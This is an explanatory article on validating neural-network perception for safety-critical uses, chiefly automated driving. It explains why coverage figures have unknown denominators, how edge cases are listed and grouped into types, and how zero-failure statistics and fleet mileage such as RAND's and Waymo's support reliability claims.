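# The denominator problem: edge cases and synthetic data in validating neural networks for safety-critical systems

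## What a coverage figure claims and which totals are unknown

Neural networks are now used in systems that can injure people, to detect pedestrians in front of driverless cars, obstacles on railway tracks and tumours in medical images. Validation means showing that such a system is safe enough for its intended use, and much of it is testing. Nobody can test every situation, so developers report coverage, the share of a stated set of conditions that their tests have exercised. The numerator is the number of conditions tested, which developers can count from the test log. The denominator is the total number of conditions in the set, which may be unknown for a network used on open streets.

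A network of this kind is a learned component, a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training data rather than written rules. The system is designed for a set of conditions called its operational design domain (ODD). The usual automotive definition, from the standard SAE J3016, includes weather and surroundings, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. An ODD might be, for example, "freeways, by day, in good weather". Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, argue that an ODD can never be more than a coarse description. An engineer can list the lanes, signs and road users at an intersection, but if the list must also include the colour, texture and lighting of each, the combinations become practically infinite.

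Recordings contain few rare situations, so developers also create them. Synthetic data are test or training inputs produced by rendering, altering real recordings or using a generative model. They are cheap and can show dangerous events without endangering anyone. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that simulation can replace field testing of rare events, but it does not determine which rare events matter.

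Coverage figures usually become evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The United Nations vehicle-regulation forum uses safety cases in its rules for fully driverless vehicles, which it adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, under the draft rules, the manufacturer uses the safety case to show that it has identified and mitigated the hazards and has validated the system sufficiently for its intended scope. When the evidence includes a coverage figure, judging whether the validation is sufficient depends partly on the figure's denominator.

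### Edge cases, corner cases and out-of-distribution inputs

The situations that matter most for coverage have several names with slightly different meanings. Koopman, Kane and Black define an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. "Rare" is relative for them, because the situation comes up often enough in a fully deployed fleet to be a problem, yet the design process missed it. They define a corner case as a combination of normal conditions, such as an iced-over road, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A corner case is not an edge case if the system copes with it without special work.

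The British standards body BSI distinguishes edge cases from corner cases by the number of parameters involved. *Edge case* (2022) describes one rare but plausible parameter value within a scenario, while *Corner case* (2020) describes a rare but plausible combination of two or more. The two entries do not fully agree on whether the combination must be rare or each value in it. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) looked for a unified definition in their survey of the field, *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, but found none. They covered both terms because other researchers often use them interchangeably.

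Machine-learning researchers start somewhere else, from the training data. An input is out-of-distribution if it does not come from the distribution that the training data represent. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, build their definition on this idea. For them a corner case is a new input x with correct label y for which

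P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of the data seen in training. An unfamiliar object in an otherwise ordinary street scene qualifies, and so does fog over the whole image if the training set had no fog. They complain that lists built from examples ignore what the network has learned. One such list classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated driving systems on the market operate only in traffic jams.

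Koopman's later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, similarly counts anything too rare in the training data as an edge case, however common it is in the world. For example, high-visibility vests are an edge case for a car whose training fleet avoided construction zones.

The number of edge cases depends on how the term is defined. Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, fog stops being a corner case once the developer adds foggy images to the training set, so the total differs between two versions of the same network. A definition based only on rarity in the world would leave out the vests. For counting, a workable definition of an edge case is a situation that is rare in operation and in which the component may fail dangerously. Common inputs that the network handles badly still matter, but ordinary testing on recorded data has a fair chance of finding them.

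Testers also have to group edge cases into types, such as "person in a wheelchair at night", and count each type as one. How finely they divide the types is a judgement. A team that separates lit from unlit streets counts two types where another team counts one, which changes any percentage of types covered.

### Why written code is easier to cover

A programmer who writes a routine for reading a speed sensor usually has a specification that names the valid range, the limits and the error values. A tester can use it to divide the inputs into classes and report how many classes the tests reached. Tools can also count the statements in the program and report the share that ran. Full coverage on either measure does not prove the program correct, but both measures have a known denominator, and two testers working from the same specification and code will arrive at roughly the same one.

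A learned component has no written specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to specify even that an image contains a car. Developers rely on data instead, and the data are always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on the assumption that the network behaves smoothly, so that for an input between two training examples, its response should lie between the two correct answers. Some learning methods have difficulty meeting that assumption, and a tester cannot tell from the code where it fails.

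Human judgement is also an unreliable guide to which inputs a network will handle badly. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of a light haze that is unremarkable to drivers but makes perception fail. Koopman reports that his team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. The National Academies describe a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. A tester who lists situations that people find difficult would probably miss all of these.

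Finding a failure in a neural network is less helpful than finding one in written code. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) gives the example of a network that classifies pictures of dogs and cats. When it mistakes a cat for a dog, no line of code contains the error, because the network's behaviour is spread over many parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows. Testers therefore cannot tell from one failure how many other inputs would fail for the same reason. Wiesbrock concludes that they can interpret test results only statistically, and that test sets must match both the range of inputs in real use and how often each kind occurs.

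What vehicles encounter on the road also changes over time. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooter riders, who are missing from many data sets and whom a detector would generally classify as pedestrians. A fleet can encounter its first scooter rider without leaving its ODD.

### One fraction, three denominators

In an invented example, a camera-based neural network has to detect obstacles in a vehicle's path. Its developers have recorded 100,000 encounters, each an occasion when the network must respond correctly. Reviewers find that 100 of these are edge cases and sort them into 63 types. Of these types, 37 occur exactly once, and the other 26 account for the remaining 63 edge cases.

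A claim about this detector can use any of three totals as its denominator. This three-way division is a working one and does not come from any standard.

| Denominator | What it counts | What the developers know |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposure | All encounters (or miles, or hours) | 100,000 recorded |
| Number of edge-case types | Every type that can occur in the ODD, seen or unseen | At least 63 |
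| Frequency of each type | All occurrences of one type in operation | For 37 types, a single sighting |

#### Total exposure

In public discussion, the denominator usually means exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) uses the phrase "denominator problem" for AI incident statistics, where the rate is the number of observed harms divided by exposure. If reported harms double in a year and exposure is unknown, nobody can tell whether the systems are failing more often, reporting or detection has improved, or twice as many systems are in use.

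Abraham, Chen and colleagues measured the weakness of bare counts in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They used a public incident database to infer what phase autonomous-vehicle incidents were in, and compared the result with California's mandatory reports. Agreement was near chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Santoro argues that the problem "largely does not exist" for autonomous vehicles, since operators count their miles and have to report their crashes. This is true of exposure, the number of miles driven. Waymo, which runs a driverless ride-hailing service, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It can therefore calculate a rate of 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for its benchmark of human drivers. This comparison doesn't require a list of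 edge cases, because real driving includes even unidentified ones in their true proportions.

However, the method works only after the miles have been driven, and only for the places and conditions in which they were driven. Waymo calls the figures retrospective validation and uses its safety case to judge readiness. A developer who has to argue for safety before deployment has no such mileage. A modest exposure total can also reveal little. If the invented detector had failed on all 100 edge cases and handled everything else correctly, its success rate over the recording would still be 99.9 percent.

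Even measuring exposure requires choosing a unit. Santoro shows this for hospitals, where one could count model outputs, clinicians' decisions made with AI advice, or patient encounters in which an AI system is active. Each unit gives a different rate for the same harms. A camera detector produces many outputs during a single encounter with an obstacle, so its error rate per image can look far better than its error rate per obstacle.

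#### The number of edge-case types

Suppose the developers now build synthetic tests for all 63 types and the detector passes them. They can report that they have covered every known type. That is half of the types if the ODD holds 126 and a tenth if it holds 630, but the test log is the same in either case.

*Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), a post on a blog about autonomous-vehicle safety, describes this as covering a percentage of an imagined zoo of edge cases when nobody has the full list of animals. In its example, a self-driving test vehicle taken to Australia misjudged distances to kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. A billion simulated miles without kangaroos would not have exposed the fault. Real miles both check how the system performs and expose it to things its developers had not thought of, but simulated miles expose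 it to such things only as far as somebody has put them in the simulation.

Adding synthetic data therefore increases the numerator much more readily than it establishes the denominator. A thousand rendered versions of each known type would give the developers 63,000 tests but still only 63 types. Engineers should add types from their knowledge of the domain, but each addition only raises the minimum number of types, and the total remains unknown. Because 37 types have been seen only once, the list is probably incomplete. Statisticians can use such counts to estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next encounter belongs to a type not yet seen.

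How much an incomplete list matters depends on the system's job. According to the same post, a system that saves a human driver from nine mistakes out of ten is still a gain, as long as it does no harm in the tenth case. A driverless car has no human driver to fall back on. The post also predicts that the rarest types will be the most numerous, in which case most of the missing types would be those with the fewest recordings.

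#### The frequency of each type

A complete list of types would still not give a failure rate. For that, the developers need the operational profile, the probability with which each situation occurs in real use. Wiesbrock's dogs and cats show why. Suppose the network recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94 percent on average. A tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86 percent. Germany has about three dogs to every four cats, so the figure for random German pictures is

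0.571 × 95% + 0.429 × 85% ≈ 90.7%.

Both testers covered both types completely. Their results differ by eight points because they mixed the types in different proportions, and either could have reached 90.7 percent by reweighting them.

Reweighting was possible because somebody had counted the pets. The obstacle detector's developers saw 37 types only once each, so they have hardly any data for estimating those weights. If encounters are independent, one sighting in 100,000 encounters gives a 95 percent confidence interval for a type's frequency of about one in 4 million to one in 18,000. Independence is also doubtful. Koopman, Kane and Black note that novel-looking pedestrians appear together on holidays such as Halloween, and that extreme weather reaches many vehicles in a region at once. A recording made in spring may miss a type that is fairly common for one week in autumn.

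Synthetic tests provide no information about these frequencies, because the developer decides how often each type appears. Developers often deliberately test rare events more frequently than they occur in operation. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but the raw pass rate then describes only the test suite. If the developers render every type equally often, the 37 types seen only once in the recording make up 59 percent of the synthetic tests, compared with 37 percent of the recorded edge cases. Their share in actual operation could be different again.

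## Listing operating conditions and edge cases

The invented detector's 63 types came from reviewers who looked through a recording, and a recording contains only what happened while the camera was running. A fuller list needs other sources. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish data-driven methods, which search existing data for edge cases, from knowledge-driven methods, in which experts anticipate cases that may be missing from every data set. A practical procedure uses both:

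1. Describe the ODD by its attributes, such as weather and road type.
2. Run a hazard analysis to work out how each attribute could cause a failure.
3. Search recordings and incident reports for rare situations.
4. Search for inputs on which the network itself fails.
5. Merge duplicate entries into types.

Engineers have no settled method for listing operating conditions and edge cases. *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (2025), a survey of ODD research, found many open challenges and few established methods.

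### Describing the ODD by attributes

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for this step, arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy. Shakeri's *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs* lists the top level as scenery (such as zones and junctions), environmental conditions (weather and illumination) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) gives guidance on writing descriptions in this form, and the standards association ASAM (2025) has published a format for exchanging them.

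Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* proposes a workflow for getting from such a description to test data. A team writes the ODD in plain language, breaks it into dimensions and turns these into a formal set of scenarios. It then checks which scenarios an existing data set contains and collects data for the others. Rabe has not yet tried the workflow on the standard driving data sets.

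The number of combinations grows quickly. If the obstacle detector's ODD has three road types, four light levels, four kinds of weather and five kinds of obstacle, there are 240 combinations, and one more attribute with three values makes 720. Rabe removes impossible combinations with logical constraints, such as one that excludes cars crossing a highway. This saves work, but an analyst can rule out something that does happen. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) includes an aeroplane on a road among the rare scenes that the driver-assistance company Mobileye has found in its data. A team should therefore record what it removed and why.

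### Working through guide words

To work out why a listed attribute would cause problems for a detector, safety engineers can use a Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Analysts divide a system into parts, list the parameters of each part, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "more", "less" and "part of". For each combination, they ask what it could mean and what harm might follow.

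*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to computer vision. Its model follows light from its source through the air to the objects in a scene, then into the camera and the algorithm. A hazard is anything along this path that loses information. The model divides the path into seven locations with 52 parameters, and pairing each parameter with each of 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some combinations had several meanings and others had none, and the final list had 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work took nine experts a year.

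For a person in front of the obstacle detector, an analyst could fill in two entries like this:

| Guide word and parameter | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard | Test requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Part of", applied to the positions of objects | A parked car hides part of the person | Only the head and shoulders are visible | The detector misses the person or misjudges the distance | People behind parked cars with a quarter, half and three quarters of the body hidden |
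| "Less", applied to the reflectance of an object | The person's clothing reflects less light than expected | The person is about as dark as the background | The detector cannot separate the person from the background | People in dark clothing against dark walls and road surfaces, at three levels of contrast |

Each entry covers one deviation. A half-hidden person in dark clothing may be harder to detect than someone who is only half-hidden or only in dark clothing, so the analyst should also list combinations of deviations, which here adds nine test requirements. Zendel and colleagues describe an entry as an informal specification for a test, so somebody still has to specify the distance, the vehicle's speed and the response that counts as a pass.

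To apply the list, a team first discards the entries that are irrelevant to its task. Six experts did this for stereo vision, which calculates distance from two camera images. They judged 289 entries relevant and 552 inapplicable, and could not decide on the other 106 from the test data alone. They then looked for the 289 hazards in KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes, and found 76 of them.

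The listed hazards do make images harder for stereo algorithms. Zendel and colleagues ran six such algorithms on three data sets, and in every case the error rate was higher in the areas that contained a hazard than in the whole image, by between 5 and 123 percent. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017), a follow-up with nine algorithms, again found that frames with hazards tended to be the difficult ones. However, the six algorithms in the original study were conventional programs, and a neural network may have weaknesses that one would not predict from a model of light and cameras.

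### Selecting tests by defect class

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, start from possible defects. In ordinary software testing, a defect class is a general kind of fault, such as division by zero, and a good test case is one that may expose such a fault at reasonable cost. For a learned component, a defect class might be a gap in the combinations of conditions tested, or sensitivity to image noise. Their process has four steps:

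1. Choose a data metric or test method and identify the defect class that it addresses.
2. Measure the test set, and add data if it falls short of the target.
3. Run the component on the new data. If its performance drops, the new data have exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat with another metric to reach other defect classes.

Sahu and Carlan call a test set adequate if it uncovers defects from every safety-critical class that the team has identified. Adequacy therefore depends on which classes the team identifies. In one of their case studies, a component marks railway track in camera images, and its test images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7 percent. But Sahu and Carlan had chosen the labels by hand, and the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. When they added artificial fog to the images, the average overlap between the predicted and the correct regions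 fell from 57.68 to 43.87 percent. The coverage figure did not reflect this weakness because its denominator included no pairs with fog.

In the other case study, artificial snow raised a network's miss rate for stop signs from 3.33 to 32.6 percent. The same network missed 98.33 percent of the stop signs in images that Sahu and Carlan had altered to produce new patterns of activity in its neurons. Such results show that an input is difficult, but the input may never occur in operation. Sahu and Carlan advise checking whether artificial attacks on a network could occur in the ODD, and these altered images need the same check before anyone adds them to a list of edge cases.

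### Searching recordings and incident reports

Incident reports supply situations that have already led to harm. In 2018 an automated test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. Ryan and McDermid report in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that the system failed to recognise the pedestrian, kept changing how it classified the person and lost information about the person's path. The obvious entry to add is "person pushing a bicycle". Another could be "object whose classification keeps changing", which an analyst working only from a list of road users would probably not have written.

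Recordings contain far more material, but most of it is ordinary. *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, from the software vendor Voxel51, describes SearchAD, a benchmark for finding rare images. Researchers at Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences assembled the benchmark from 11 driving data sets. Each of its 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of 344,966 annotated frames, or less than 0.08 percent.

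Teams can now search driving logs in plain language by having a language model turn the query into a program. *Technical Report for Argoverse2 Scenario Mining Challenges on Iterative Error Correction* (2025) describes a common mistake in which the model swaps the two objects in a relation, so that a search for a car in front of a pedestrian becomes a search for a pedestrian in front of a car. The program runs without an error message, so anyone who counts the results without looking at them will count the wrong kind of scenario.

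A taxonomy of corner cases can show a team which areas it has neglected. Rahmani and colleagues describe one by Breitenstein and colleagues that ranks visual corner cases by how hard they are to detect, from faults in individual pixels to patterns that develop over a whole scenario. Another, by Heidecker and colleagues, covers several kinds of sensor and has four layers: sensor, content, temporal and method. A dirty lens would belong in the sensor layer and a fallen tree in the content layer. The method layer covers cases that arise from the learned model. *Corner cases in machine learning processes* notes that developers currently pay little attention to method-layer cases.

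### The objection to human categories

Ryan and McDermid argue in their position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference that lists like these are fundamentally flawed because people describe an ODD in words such as "fog" and "pedestrian", while a neural network processes arrays of numbers. The inputs that the network treats alike may not correspond to any human category. In their example, a detector labelled a piece of street art on a building as a bus. An analyst listing the hazards of bus detection could easily leave out street art.

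They think a more detailed ODD, more edge-case tests and more training data will at best close a few more gaps, and may give developers false confidence. They would rather examine the network to find out where it works, then design safeguards for the gaps. They are unsure whether this is feasible, partly because somebody would have to translate the network's internal divisions into terms a safety engineer can use.

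The paper is short and reports no experiment, but its argument fits the earlier failures of perception systems on haze and yellow clothing. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at Bosch had reached a similar view in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020). They consider it hardly possible to predict which rare situations will be critical for a network. They still start by listing conditions in human terms, then look for gaps in the raw data, for example by training a second network to compress the images into a few numbers and sampling from the compressed form.

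Listing conditions in human terms also has practical benefits. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, point out that when a weakness matches an ODD attribute, developers know what data to collect. Operators can also act on it, for example by keeping vehicles off the road in fog, which they could not do for a group of inputs that nobody can describe. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a human list is complete, but not a good reason to do without one.

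### Searching for the network's own failures

Developers may be able to recover some of the network's divisions by studying where it fails. Heller and Gurung define a corner case as unexpectedly poor performance in *Highly Automated Corner Cases Extraction*. An analyst using their method models how performance depends on a known factor, such as brightness, and selects the images whose results are in the worst 10 percent for their brightness. The model already accounts for the difficulty of dark images, so darkness alone does not put an image in this group. The analyst then looks for another factor that explains the remaining failures, adds it to the model and repeats the search.

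Clustering automates more of the work. A network can convert each image into a long list of numbers, called its features. An algorithm then groups the failures whose images have similar features, and engineers inspect each group to see what the images share. For a network that checks who is sitting in a car, one group might show child seats with a bag in them. In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), one clustering method produced between 14 and 71 groups for each of six networks. With five images per group, engineers would typically have to inspect only about 5 percent of the failures.

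*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) provides the most favourable evidence. It compares 99 ways of clustering failures. With the best ones, on average 94.3 percent of the images in a group shared the same cause, and the groups captured 96.7 percent of all causes. The method also worked for causes behind fewer than 10 percent of the failures. However, the researchers had created these causes themselves, including poor lighting and wrongly configured cameras, so that they could score the groups against a known answer. The result shows that clustering can recover causes that people have already named, which are not the ones that worry Ryan and McDermid.

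Naming a group is also less reliable than it seems. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 people 40 groups of images and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. The researchers then tested each description on other images that matched it. People were right more often with groups from two clustering algorithms than with random failures, but different people often described the same group differently. A description that fitted most of the images in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer.

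Tools that look for patterns in a model's failures can also miss rare types. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for examining vision models, looks for dense groups of failures and discards isolated ones as noise. The obstacle detector's developers have only one sighting of each of 37 types. If each sighting contributes one image, a tool of this kind could discard the failures on all 37.

Other methods use models trained on images and text to describe the failures in words. Gannamaneni and colleagues label each object with attributes from the ODD, such as clothing colour, and search for combinations with high error rates. The labels are less accurate for pedestrians who are poorly lit or mostly hidden, and who are also hard to detect, so the researchers had to develop a statistical correction. Because they choose the attributes beforehand, the search cannot find a weakness that those attributes don't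 describe.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method from Apple, uses a language model to propose descriptions of possible failures, some from general knowledge and some from patterns in the images. A second model scores how well each object fits a description, and the method keeps the description if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. The method's precision among the top ten results was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for earlier methods. But three experts defined the failure groups in the benchmark, and the researchers replaced every error outside those groups with the correct answer, so the test included no failures that the experts had not named.

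These methods can add entries that no analyst would have thought of, if the failures recur in the available images. None of the experiments measures what share of a network's unnamed weaknesses the methods find.

### Mobileye's failure mining

Mobileye has built this kind of search into a system called Meteor, which it described in two company posts in May 2026. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, Meteor works on millions of hours of driving data. A model that handles both images and language has written a description of about 120 words for each clip and scored it for qualities such as visibility and rarity. The search then proceeds as follows:

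1. An AI agent examines a failure of the current driving model and proposes a cause. In one example, the model seems to need a visible head, torso and legs before it recognises a person.
2. The agent writes search queries that fit the proposed cause, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
3. It retrieves matching scenes and runs the driving model on them. If the results are significantly worse than average, it accepts the cause.
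4. It passes examples to the driving model for training. Where real examples are too few, a generative model makes more.

The head-torso-leg example partly answers Ryan and McDermid. It describes a condition inside the network in words an engineer can test, and few analysts would have written it down beforehand. The team would need separate examples for validation, because the network has trained on the ones Meteor retrieved.

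Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail is huge but "enumerable" with the right tools. This conclusion depends on their treating a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name, which leaves out any weakness it cannot put into words. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) adds that Meteor does not pursue "black swan" events, meaning combinations of rare conditions that are practically unrepeatable. Excluding them is sensible for training, since a network learns little from a single odd event, but they still belong in a safety denominator. Neither post reports how many failure types Meteor has found or estimates how many it has missed.

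### Merging entries into types

The finished list will contain overlaps. An incident report might contribute "person pushing a bicycle", the guide-word analysis "person partly hidden by an object", and the failure search "legs not visible". The team can merge two entries if one test requirement would cover both, and keep them separate if engineers expect the network to fail on them for different reasons. It should settle the list before it sees the final test results, because otherwise it could merge an entry the network failed with one it passed.

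The list also needs a version number. Ryan and McDermid warn that retraining can substantially change the conditions in which a network works, so entries from a failure search may apply only to the version of the network that produced them. Even a list that does not depend on a particular network can change. The CV-HAZOP list had 947 entries in 2015, and its authors invited others to extend it. *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (Murschitz, 2018) put it at about 1,500. This increase does not mean that the hazards themselves grew by half in three years.

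Splitting a type has a similar effect. Suppose "pedestrian at night" is one of the detector's 63 types and accounts for five of the recorded edge cases. A second analyst divides it by clothing (dark, light or reflective) and by posture (standing, walking, crouching or lying). This turns one type into 12, and the list grows from 63 to 74.

If the synthetic tests for this type showed only people standing in dark clothing, coverage drops from 100 percent to 63 out of 74, or 85 percent. If the five recorded pedestrians all differ in clothing or posture, the number of types seen exactly once rises from 37 to 42. The two analysts can therefore get different figures for the same streets, recording and detector. Results on development data can help decide whether the split is worthwhile, for example if the detector misses people lying down much more often than people standing.

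## How much real data a claim about rare cases needs

Once a team has listed its edge cases, it has to show how reliably the detector handles them. One kind of evidence is a run of real encounters without a failure, and a short calculation gives the number of encounters needed to support a given reliability claim.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the detector fails in any one encounter with probability p, and encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the team chooses n so that a detector at the limit of acceptability would have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean run:

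(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Conversely, n encounters without a failure support the claim that p is below about 3/n. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. A detector exactly at that limit would fail three times on average in that many encounters, so seeing no failures would be surprising.

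The confidence level describes how hard the test is to pass. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 percent confidence means an unacceptable system would rarely pass, which differs from a 95 percent probability that this particular system is acceptable. The team needs about 46,000 encounters at 99 percent confidence, but only about 7,000 at 50 percent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO 21448, the automotive standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, does not prescribe a level.

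A good detector can fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure probability is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, it still has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 encounters. A team that wants to allow one failure can plan a run of about 47,000 encounters from the start. The team cannot plan for 30,000 and extend the run only after seeing a failure, because a detector exactly at the required limit would then pass 7.6 percent of the time rather than 5 percent. Betschinske and colleagues warn against this practice, known as optional stopping.

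### Applying the bound to one edge-case type

If the invented detector had handled all 100,000 recorded encounters correctly, the team could claim an overall failure probability below about 1 in 33,000. For the 100 edge cases taken together, the upper limit on the failure probability would be about 3 percent. For each of the 37 types seen only once, it would be a practically worthless 95 percent.

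Suppose the team wants to show that the detector misses a person in a wheelchair at night less than 1 percent of the time. By the exact formula, the team needs 299 examples with no failures. If this type occurs once in 100,000 encounters, collecting them takes about 30 million encounters, or 300 times the existing recording. If nobody has seen a type, there are no examples of it to count.

The same 30 million encounters also include examples of other types, so the team does not have to collect data separately for each of its 63 types. But because it is making 63 claims, each with a 5 percent risk of being wrong, it must allow for the higher risk that at least one is wrong. A simple correction divides the 5 percent among the claims, which raises the requirement to 711 examples per type, or about 71 million encounters for types that occur once in 100,000 encounters.

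The team can save time by staging real examples. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method from ISO 21448 that splits a failure rate into two parts:

failures from one type per encounter = frequency of the type × probability of failure when it occurs.

For a type seen once in 100,000 encounters, the upper end of the confidence interval for its frequency was about one in 18,000. Suppose the team stages 368 encounters with wheelchair users at night on a closed track, and the detector handles them all. This supports a failure probability below 1 percent at 97.5 percent confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives an upper limit of one failure of this type in 1.8 million encounters. The overall confidence is at least 95 percent, because each limit has a 2.5 percent risk of being wrong. Showing this from road data alone would take about 5.4 million encounters.

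The saving depends on the detector failing as often on the track as it would on the road. Tests with three volunteers in one car park would be poor evidence of how often it fails across the range of wheelchairs, clothing and street lighting in the ODD. Synthetic examples have to meet the same condition.

### Road mileage before and after release

The best-known application of the bound is Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that autonomous vehicles had a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 vehicles 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

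Kalra and Paddock also asked how far vehicles would have to drive if some deaths did occur. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. If the vehicles were 20 percent safer than human drivers, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles. Claims about more frequent events need far less driving. The zero-failure distance is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

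Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to the first of these totals, but they do not complete that test, which allows no deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The benchmarks also differ, because the 2013 figure covers all American roads and Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in the areas where it operates.

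Driverless cars have covered enough miles to support claims about less severe crashes. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. An outside study by IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute, also found a lower crash rate. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles was 68 percent below that of human drivers.

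This record supports a claim about average safety in the places and conditions driven, but it does not give a failure rate for each type of edge case. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) sorts crashes into 11 types, which Waymo still uses. Waymo had seven injury crashes of the "pedestrian" type, compared with 93 expected of human drivers, but that count does not show how often its cars encountered a person in a wheelchair at night. If they did so once in a million miles, the record would contain about 271 such encounters, fewer than the 299 needed for a 1 percent limit on the failure rate.

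The comparison is inconclusive even for some of the broad crash types. Waymo had nine head-on crashes between vehicles in which an airbag deployed, against a benchmark of 13, a difference that is not statistically significant.

People disagree about how much the mileage calculation matters for regulation. On a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, Derek Jones objected that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a vehicle is safe enough to allow mass operation. A fleet of 100,000 cars can supply evidence only after somebody has decided to allow that. He compared the decision with certifying a new airliner, where good accident statistics for earlier types do not show whether the new type has a fatal design defect.

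### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes independent encounters, an unchanged system, an unchanged environment and a correct count of failures. Real test programmes can violate all four assumptions.

Consecutive camera images are the clearest example of dependence. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume that images taken less than a metre apart are probably highly correlated, and that little correlation remains after ten metres. Whole encounters can also depend on each other. Suppose 30,000 encounters come in groups of ten, such as ten encounters with the same parked lorry, and the detector always handles all ten in a group the same way. The team has only 3,000 independent results, and the limit it can claim rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

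In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) say they believe dependence has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but they call for further study. The effect of grouping as strong as in the lorry example would not be negligible. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) model dependence by adding a second unknown, the probability of a failure immediately after another failure.

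Test results from before a software update may not apply after it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same software version, so each version needs some road testing of its own. This holds even after a long record of improvement, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a single update can make a system worse even when the trend is good. Waymo combines crashes from all its software releases because splitting the miles would leave too few for each. This is reasonable for measuring the service's effect to date, but it gives no separate rate for the newest release.

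The environment can change with the season, the city or the traffic. Waymo's cities get almost no snow, so its crash rates aren't evidence of how safely it drives in snow. A team can drive more in difficult conditions and reweight the results, but it needs some experience of those conditions first.

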